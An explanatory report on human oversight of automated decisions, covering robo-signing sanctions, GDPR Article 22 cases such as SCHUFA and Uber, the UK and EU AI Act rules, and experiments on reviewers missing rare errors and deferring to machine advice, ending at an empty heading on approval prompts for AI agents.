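Some companies repeated the conduct after a court had punished it. A Florida judge sanctioned GMAC in 2006 over a false affidavit, and the company promised to change its procedures, but three years later its employee Stephan was signing 10,000 documents a month. JPMorgan Chase admitted in 2015 that it had filed more than 50,000 notices in bankruptcy courts with improper signatures, made under penalty of perjury. More than 25,000 carried the names of former employees or of people who had no part in checking them. The rule requiring these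 notices took effect in December 2011, more than a year after the foreclosure scandal broke and two months before Chase joined the national settlement.

From October 2010, New York courts required a second signature in each foreclosure case. The lender's lawyer had to certify personally that he or she had taken reasonable steps to confirm the papers were accurate. New foreclosure cases fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011. Some of the fall came from the banks' own suspensions of foreclosures, but lawyers were also reluctant to vouch for files they had not checked, and many cases stalled before the certificate was due. By 2013 new filings had returned to about their 2009 level. The requirement had slowed lenders for a while, which suggests that lawyers took the personal risk seriously, but it is unclear from the number of filings whether they were checking the papers more carefully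 or had become used to signing.

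## The European right to a decision made by a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader than the signature rules for court papers, which cover only particular documents. It has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any important decision that software makes about a person, from refusing a loan to closing a driver's account. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation usually has neither kind of effect.

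The idea is much older than the GDPR. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and in 1995 an EU directive extended a similar protection to other decisions across the Union.

Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, must meet stricter conditions.

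An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a person take part in every decision, which makes Article 22 a per-action rule. Or it can use an exception and involve a person only when someone asks, much as health insurers review a denial again only if the patient appeals.

### The word "solely"

Read literally, the word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by adding a token human. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applications a day. If a clerk has to click "confirm" on each rejection, the lender can say that none of them was solely automated. If the clerk spent 1.2 seconds on each one, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did on each denial, the whole day's rejections would take 20 minutes.

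The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines finished in 2018 that a decision still counts as fully automated if a person routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how far people are involved, and at what stage. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and don't specify how often a reviewer should disagree with the software.

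Under the same guidelines, a high volume of cases can sometimes justify deciding without human involvement. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to produce a shortlist. One person spending five minutes on each of 20,000 applications would need about 42 working weeks to read them all.

### SCHUFA and the credit score

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also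 said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ challenged the rejection in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

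The CJEU applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the court read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody seriously disputed because software produced the score. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", and the CJEU accepted this as enough.

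The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not have given her one either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

Having a loan officer confirm each refusal would not have helped SCHUFA, because the automated decision had already happened when its software produced the score. To change the legal result, the officer would have needed other information, such as the applicant's income or an explanation for an old debt, and the authority to lend despite a poor score. Officers would also have had to approve such loans often enough that a poor score no longer decided nearly every case, though the CJEU did not say how often that is.

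The test has awkward consequences. The same SCHUFA calculation is a "decision" when a lender follows the score but not when a lender treats it as a minor factor. A lender with good reason to follow a very accurate score would also seem more automated than one that ignored poor scores at random. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, published a commentary questioning whether a score is really a decision and noting that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

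The ruling still allows credit scoring, but a score that lenders rely on this heavily must fit one of the exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### Uber's Risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what people had done in an automated process at Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the case, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side, and the drivers lost significant income. They asked Uber for the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions.

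Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud and that people made the decisions. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. In 2021 the court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

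The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the judges found no evidence that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". They had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

The two courts differed mainly over proof. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure affected what happened to drivers. Requiring two employees to agree protects a driver very little if both see only the software's fraud signal. By the appeal court's reasoning, the staff should have examined the evidence behind the signal, listened to the driver and been free to restore the account, and Uber would have needed records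 showing this.

Three of the four drivers won, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court found too little evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request. It issued two related rulings the same day, one against the ride company Ola. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the three rulings required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and roughly how much weight each carried. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

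*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the district court later imposed a €584,000 penalty because Uber still had not explained the dismissal of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

Metikoš regards the rulings as only a partial victory because the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The drivers got an explanation because Uber's human review was a sham. If the review had been real, they would have had no right to one, however much the software influenced the result. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority took the opposite view, which Metikoš prefers. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act should partly fill this gap by letting people ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in many important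 decisions, even if a person made the final decision.

### The 2026 fine and the platform work directive

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) called it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber said that its policies included human reviews and that it would appeal.

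The finding on temporary suspensions is the harder one for companies to follow. If an account is being used for fraud, the losses continue until a reviewer suspends it. But a suspended driver loses income from the first hour, and a review the next day can only shorten the suspension.

The EU had already adopted a stricter rule for this kind of work in October 2024. Its directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The requirement omits the word "solely", so a company cannot comply by showing that a person played some part. The directive also protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding the software. It does not specify what they must read or how long they must take, so a platform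 could still give one person 1,000 suspensions to approve in a day.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation can now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention. Much tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

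The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the test from the EU regulators' guidelines into the statute. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. Parallel provisions for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects, somewhat like the American rules that require a doctor for denials but not for approvals.

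The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
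- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late. If the HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, a person has made the decision.

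This is as clear a per-action rule as any regulator has written, but most organisations can now choose whether to follow it. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each one properly for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff. If the lender automated its decisions and 2% of applicants challenged them, reviewing each challenge for half an hour would take 1,000 hours. Because this cheaper option is lawful, the lender has less reason to pay a clerk to click "confirm", which may make the system more honest. It also means that no person would look at most applicants' cases. Very few American patients appeal health insurance decisions, and many British borrowers may likewise accept a wrong refusal.

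A company can still avoid having to provide the safeguards by exaggerating its human involvement. The ICO has found signs that this involvement is often weak. It spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, that employers often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight. The draft impact assessment for the new guidance, ICO (2026), also refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Neither finding shows how many applicants software wrongly rejected.

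The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to finish the text in the summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission wants to move some way in the same direction. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement of when organisations may make one. It would keep the three exceptions and the right to ask for human intervention.

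The main practical change is to the exception for contracts. Under the current guidelines, automating a decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective but less intrusive means. A bank that already employs loan officers may therefore find it hard to rely on this exception. The Commission's text would let the bank rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. Many European lenders could then stop having a person review every application and offer human review only to applicants who object.

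The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it expects to do in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Much of the dispute so far has been about cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. Until the EU adopts a final text, Article 22 remains as it was when the CJEU ruled on SCHUFA.

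### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. Companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

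- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human act for each decision. A bank could comply while its software made thousands of decisions an hour, as long as a suitable person could follow what the software was doing and step in. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each decision.

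The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Even training does not reliably prevent this bias, so a warning on the screen is unlikely to be enough. A designer could do more by hiding the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, though this would make every case slower. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

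These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires human checks on each automated result in one case, remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face.

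Suppose a stadium compares 50,000 visitors at each game with a list of banned fans, and the software wrongly flags one visitor in 1,000. That produces 50 false matches. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would let five innocent people be turned away. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently, the stadium would turn away an average of one innocent person every two games.

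The two reviewers' mistakes will probably not be independent. The software flags people because they look like somebody on the list, so the hardest false matches are close lookalikes, and both reviewers will be comparing the same two pictures. The word "separately" suggests that the second reviewer should not just endorse the first one's answer. But according to the Act's explanatory text, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. If the logs also record times, an inspector could see whether the second check took only half a second.

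The requirement may not cover the largest users, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of such a system. This again leaves open how much one officer must do for a decision not to be based "solely" on the output.

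### Polish job seekers and the 0.58% override rate

The best-known figure on how overseers behave under such a European rule comes from Poland's employment offices. A counsellor asked each unemployed person 24 questions and entered the answers in a computer, which scored how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, then assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile could get very little. Because the counsellor could change the profile, the software officially only assisted a human decision.

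The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, but on the ground that parliament should have specified by statute what data the offices could collect. The offices stopped using the system in 2019.

On its own, the 0.58% could mean that the software was nearly always right or that counsellors hardly ever questioned it. Some simple arithmetic makes the first explanation unlikely. Counsellors cannot have corrected more wrong profiles than the total number they changed, so

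catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If the software put 10% of people in the wrong group, the counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. They could have caught half of its mistakes only if it was wrong in at most 1.16% of cases. Its 24 questions are unlikely to have sorted people with such different lives into three groups that accurately. The EDPS also reports that counsellors were overworked and that managers discouraged or prohibited changes. This too points to idle review, though the counsellors may not have been idle by choice.

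The figure may understate how much judgement the counsellors used. They entered the answers themselves, so a counsellor who thought someone needed more help could have recorded a vague answer more favourably before the computer calculated the profile. The count of overrides would not include this. It would be poor oversight, however, because nobody could later see that the counsellor had disagreed with the software or why.

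An employment office could find out what a low override rate means by having counsellors assess a random sample of people without seeing the computer's result. If they chose the same profile as the computer in 99% of cases, a 0.58% override rate would be reassuring, though the office might reasonably question whether the review was worth its cost. If they chose a different profile in 20% of cases, then seeing the computer's result was changing their decisions. The office would still need to find out which profile was right, for example by having a panel examine the disputed cases with fuller information.

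Such a test would also help an honest company in court. The CJEU noted that banks nearly always followed poor scores and treated this as a sign that the score decided the outcome. The Amsterdam judges held Uber's lack of examples against it. Both inferences are reasonable when the organisation offers no better evidence, but they could count against a company whose reviewers work carefully and rarely find a mistake. Results from a blind sample would give judges some evidence of whether the reviewers were making their own judgments.

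## Experiments on people who check a machine's output

Nobody could calculate the catch rate of Poland's job counsellors, because nobody knew which profiles were wrong. In experiments, psychologists choose the cases themselves, so they know how many bad ones a person should have stopped. Some experiments vary how often bad cases appear and others vary whether a machine's advice is right, and both factors greatly affect the catch rate.

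### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for target objects in images resembling X-rayed baggage. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. No machine advised the volunteers, so rarity alone explains the difference.

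A person who approves a machine's actions one by one is usually looking for rare mistakes, because few organisations would keep a machine that was wrong half the time. Improving the machine makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch, but the person still misses fewer in total. In 1,000 images, the volunteers would miss 35 targets if 500 of the images contained one, and 3 if only 10 did.

Trained staff show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to the study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one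 session of about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The clinic and the session differed in more than rarity. During the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so motivation is unlikely to explain their better results. But the experiment was small, and only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic.

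Wolfe and colleagues also tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding them in that set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. The players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a person who stops bad cases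 every day may miss a kind of bad case that turns up only once in a thousand cases.

### Poorer sight or a higher threshold

People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. It found no reliable change in d′, which measures how well people tell targets from harmless objects, but the threshold for raising an alarm rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift.

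A higher threshold can greatly reduce the catch rate even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who stops 16% of good cases catches 84% of the bad ones. If the same reviewer stops only 1% of good cases, the catch rate falls to 37%.

Raising the threshold is often sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should stop a case only if

strength of evidence > (good cases ÷ bad cases) × (cost of stopping a good case ÷ cost of passing a bad one)

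Here the strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the case were bad than if it were good. If passing a bad case is as harmful as stopping a good one, the threshold for stopping a case is 1 when half the cases are bad and 99 when 1% are. If passing a bad case is 99 times as harmful, the threshold when 1% are bad falls to 1. Missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test, so radiologists who raise their threshold simply because cancer is rare may be making a serious mistake.

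The radiologists in the hospital study seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic than in the later session, as well as having a higher threshold for flagging a case. They wrongly flagged 20% of the planted healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the later session. Combined with the catch rates, those figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. With only 50 cancers and results pooled across readers, the difference may be partly chance, but lapses of attention could also produce it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets in their experiment with 60 people to such lapses.

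Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. They found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People seldom get such immediate feedback at work, so some laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Shifts were also larger in smaller studies, which suggests that journals may have selectively published the more striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

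### Wrong advice from a machine

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would correct a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

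*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that did not exist. The table compares the two experiments by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
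|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures for wrong suggestions measure how often radiologists corrected the machine's mistakes. The least experienced corrected about one in five, and the most experienced corrected fewer than half. That experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so right suggestions may have caused part of the gap by improving the ratings. The aneurysm experiment did include unaided reading. Its result for the most experienced readers is encouraging, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

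Neither experiment shows how many patients wrong advice would harm. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. If real mistakes are much less frequent, readers may trust the system more, and they may also miss a larger share of the mistakes because they see them so rarely.

A reviewer can also recognise that a machine is wrong and still act on its advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists saw cancer risk estimates from a language model. They rated each image and separately recommended what to do for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases that they rated correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. They gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation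 in only 4.3% of evaluations. An employer that tested only whether its reviewers could spot mistakes would therefore overestimate how many mistakes they would stop.

Recruiters may follow biased AI recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes influenced by them.

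### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green used earlier evidence of this kind to challenge laws that require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

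Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Letting people override the software often makes decisions worse, because they reject good advice as well as bad. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Rules that require meaningful involvement usually call for a reviewer who understands the software, but in experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust its wrong answers more.

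Green's second objection is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such software is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be trustworthy. The judge's discretion let the court avoid deciding whether COMPAS was trustworthy.

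Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to show that oversight works before adopting the software. It would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and test how people use it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. An elected body or the public would have to approve the plan, and the agency would monitor its staff afterwards. If tests did not show that the software improved people's decisions, people would normally go on deciding without it. Green would reject some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well the reviewers performed.

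### Replies to Green

Crootof and colleagues share many of Green's doubts, but a reviewer could fill some of the roles they list, such as treating people with dignity, without catching any mistakes. This does not justify most of the rules in Green's survey, since governments usually defend them as protection against wrong or biased decisions. Because reviewers can serve different purposes, a test of oversight has to measure how well they serve the government's actual one.

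Some staff do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, and found that workers were less likely to follow those scores. The workers also had the caller's account and other records about the family, which could show that a score was wrong. Green cites this study but regards it as an exception to most of the research.

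Green's proposal also sets a higher standard for a person working with software than for a person working alone. If the software failed its tests, the agency would keep its existing process, even if nobody had measured how many mistakes that process made. A fairer test would compare the existing process directly with the one that uses software.

### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Swedish researchers compared this practice with using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022.

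In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI had obviously made a mistake.

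Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the other group 109,692, a 44% reduction after adjusting for group size.

To calculate the catch rate, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted the cancers that screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, they defined these as cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rates they report amount to about 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening therefore caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.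 The lower number of later diagnoses in the AI group could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that AI did not increase them by more than 20%.

The results are strong evidence against requiring two human readers for every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. The AI method found 1.4 more per 1,000 women than two radiologists did, with far fewer readings. However, the second radiologist at the Swedish hospital could see the first one's verdict, and two radiologists who judged separately might have found more cancers.

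The trial does not support removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI's risk scores, its marks on suspicious areas or how it allocated second readings. One hospital unit did all the reading with one AI program, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women if nobody had found them, though most were invasive.

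A separate Swedish study comes closer to testing AI without a human reader. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, researchers led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute found that AI with one radiologist and AI alone each performed about as well as two radiologists.

### Planted test cases

Planting bad cases among the real ones makes bad cases seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 real displays, and showing the students each planted T after they answered, raised the share of real Ts they found. The students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T, and false alarms stayed rare.

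The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, but planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os. A third experiment planted both letters, one four times as often as the other, and tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Their catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Their eyes went sooner to shapes resembling the more often planted letter, but they did not look at more letters before giving up. Planted cases may therefore do little to help people catch a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

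Planting enough cases can also add a lot of work. In the first experiment, the planted cases brought the share of displays with a target to 25%. Reaching that share in a queue where 1% of cases are bad would take 320 planted cases for every 1,000 real ones, or almost a third more cases to check. The 100 mammograms planted in the American hospital were enough to measure its radiologists' catch rate, but cancer was still rare among the mammograms they read.

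In the United States, an airport screener whose monthly score on planted threat images falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues think the images may also help screeners find real threats, but their evidence comes from students looking for letters. Wolfe's team had earlier tried grouping the test cases into short bursts in which targets were common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this increased both detection and false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases did not improve the catch rate over having two people read each image.

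### Forced delays

A rule can easily require people to wait before they answer, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Wolfe's team tried a delay, and people still missed more targets when targets were rare. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues cites another experiment in which a delay did reduce the shift in threshold. One possible reason for the difference is that some people miss targets because they press "absent" out of habit before they have finished looking. A delay could prevent that, as could a button that lets them correct their last answer. Neither would help someone who had looked at the case and judged it harmless.

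A ten-second delay on each of 1,000 cases adds two hours and 47 minutes of waiting, during which the reviewer may think about something else.

Other ways of encouraging a longer search have also failed to eliminate the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. One team eliminated the effect by asking people which object looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. At an airport, this would mean picking out the most suspicious object in every bag. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen object really was a target.

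### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Some of them saw the advice only after recording their own opinion. Those who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, the extra step did not make them take longer overall, though this may not hold for other tasks.

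On this evidence, answering first makes people more independent but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) got a more favourable result in an experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced reliance on its wrong answers more than explanations did, though people liked these designs less.

The Swedish trial used a partial version of this method. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then turned the marks on, but they could see the overall risk score from the start. The researchers did not test the effect of showing the marks immediately.

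### Fewer and riskier cases

When the riskiest cases go to a separate queue, the people who read that queue also see bad cases more often. Earlier studies of the program used in Sweden found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had a risk score of 10. If that held in the trial, about one in 18 mammograms in the high-risk queue contained a cancer that screening could find, compared with about one in 1,200 of the rest. The radiologists worked from separate lists, so they knew whether they were reading high-risk mammograms.

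*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such a queue may change a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. This could lead to too many false alarms, but the Swedish trial found no significant increase. Sorting was also the only one of these remedies that reduced the work, and its main costs are the software and the testing needed to trust it.

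The danger lies in the cases that the machine wrongly rates as low-risk. In the earlier studies, more than half of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings had received a score below 10. In the trial, a scan with such a score would have gone to a single radiologist, in a queue where cancer was even rarer than usual. Planted test cases would be most useful in that queue, because readers there have the least reason to expect a mistake.

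## Approval prompts for AI agents

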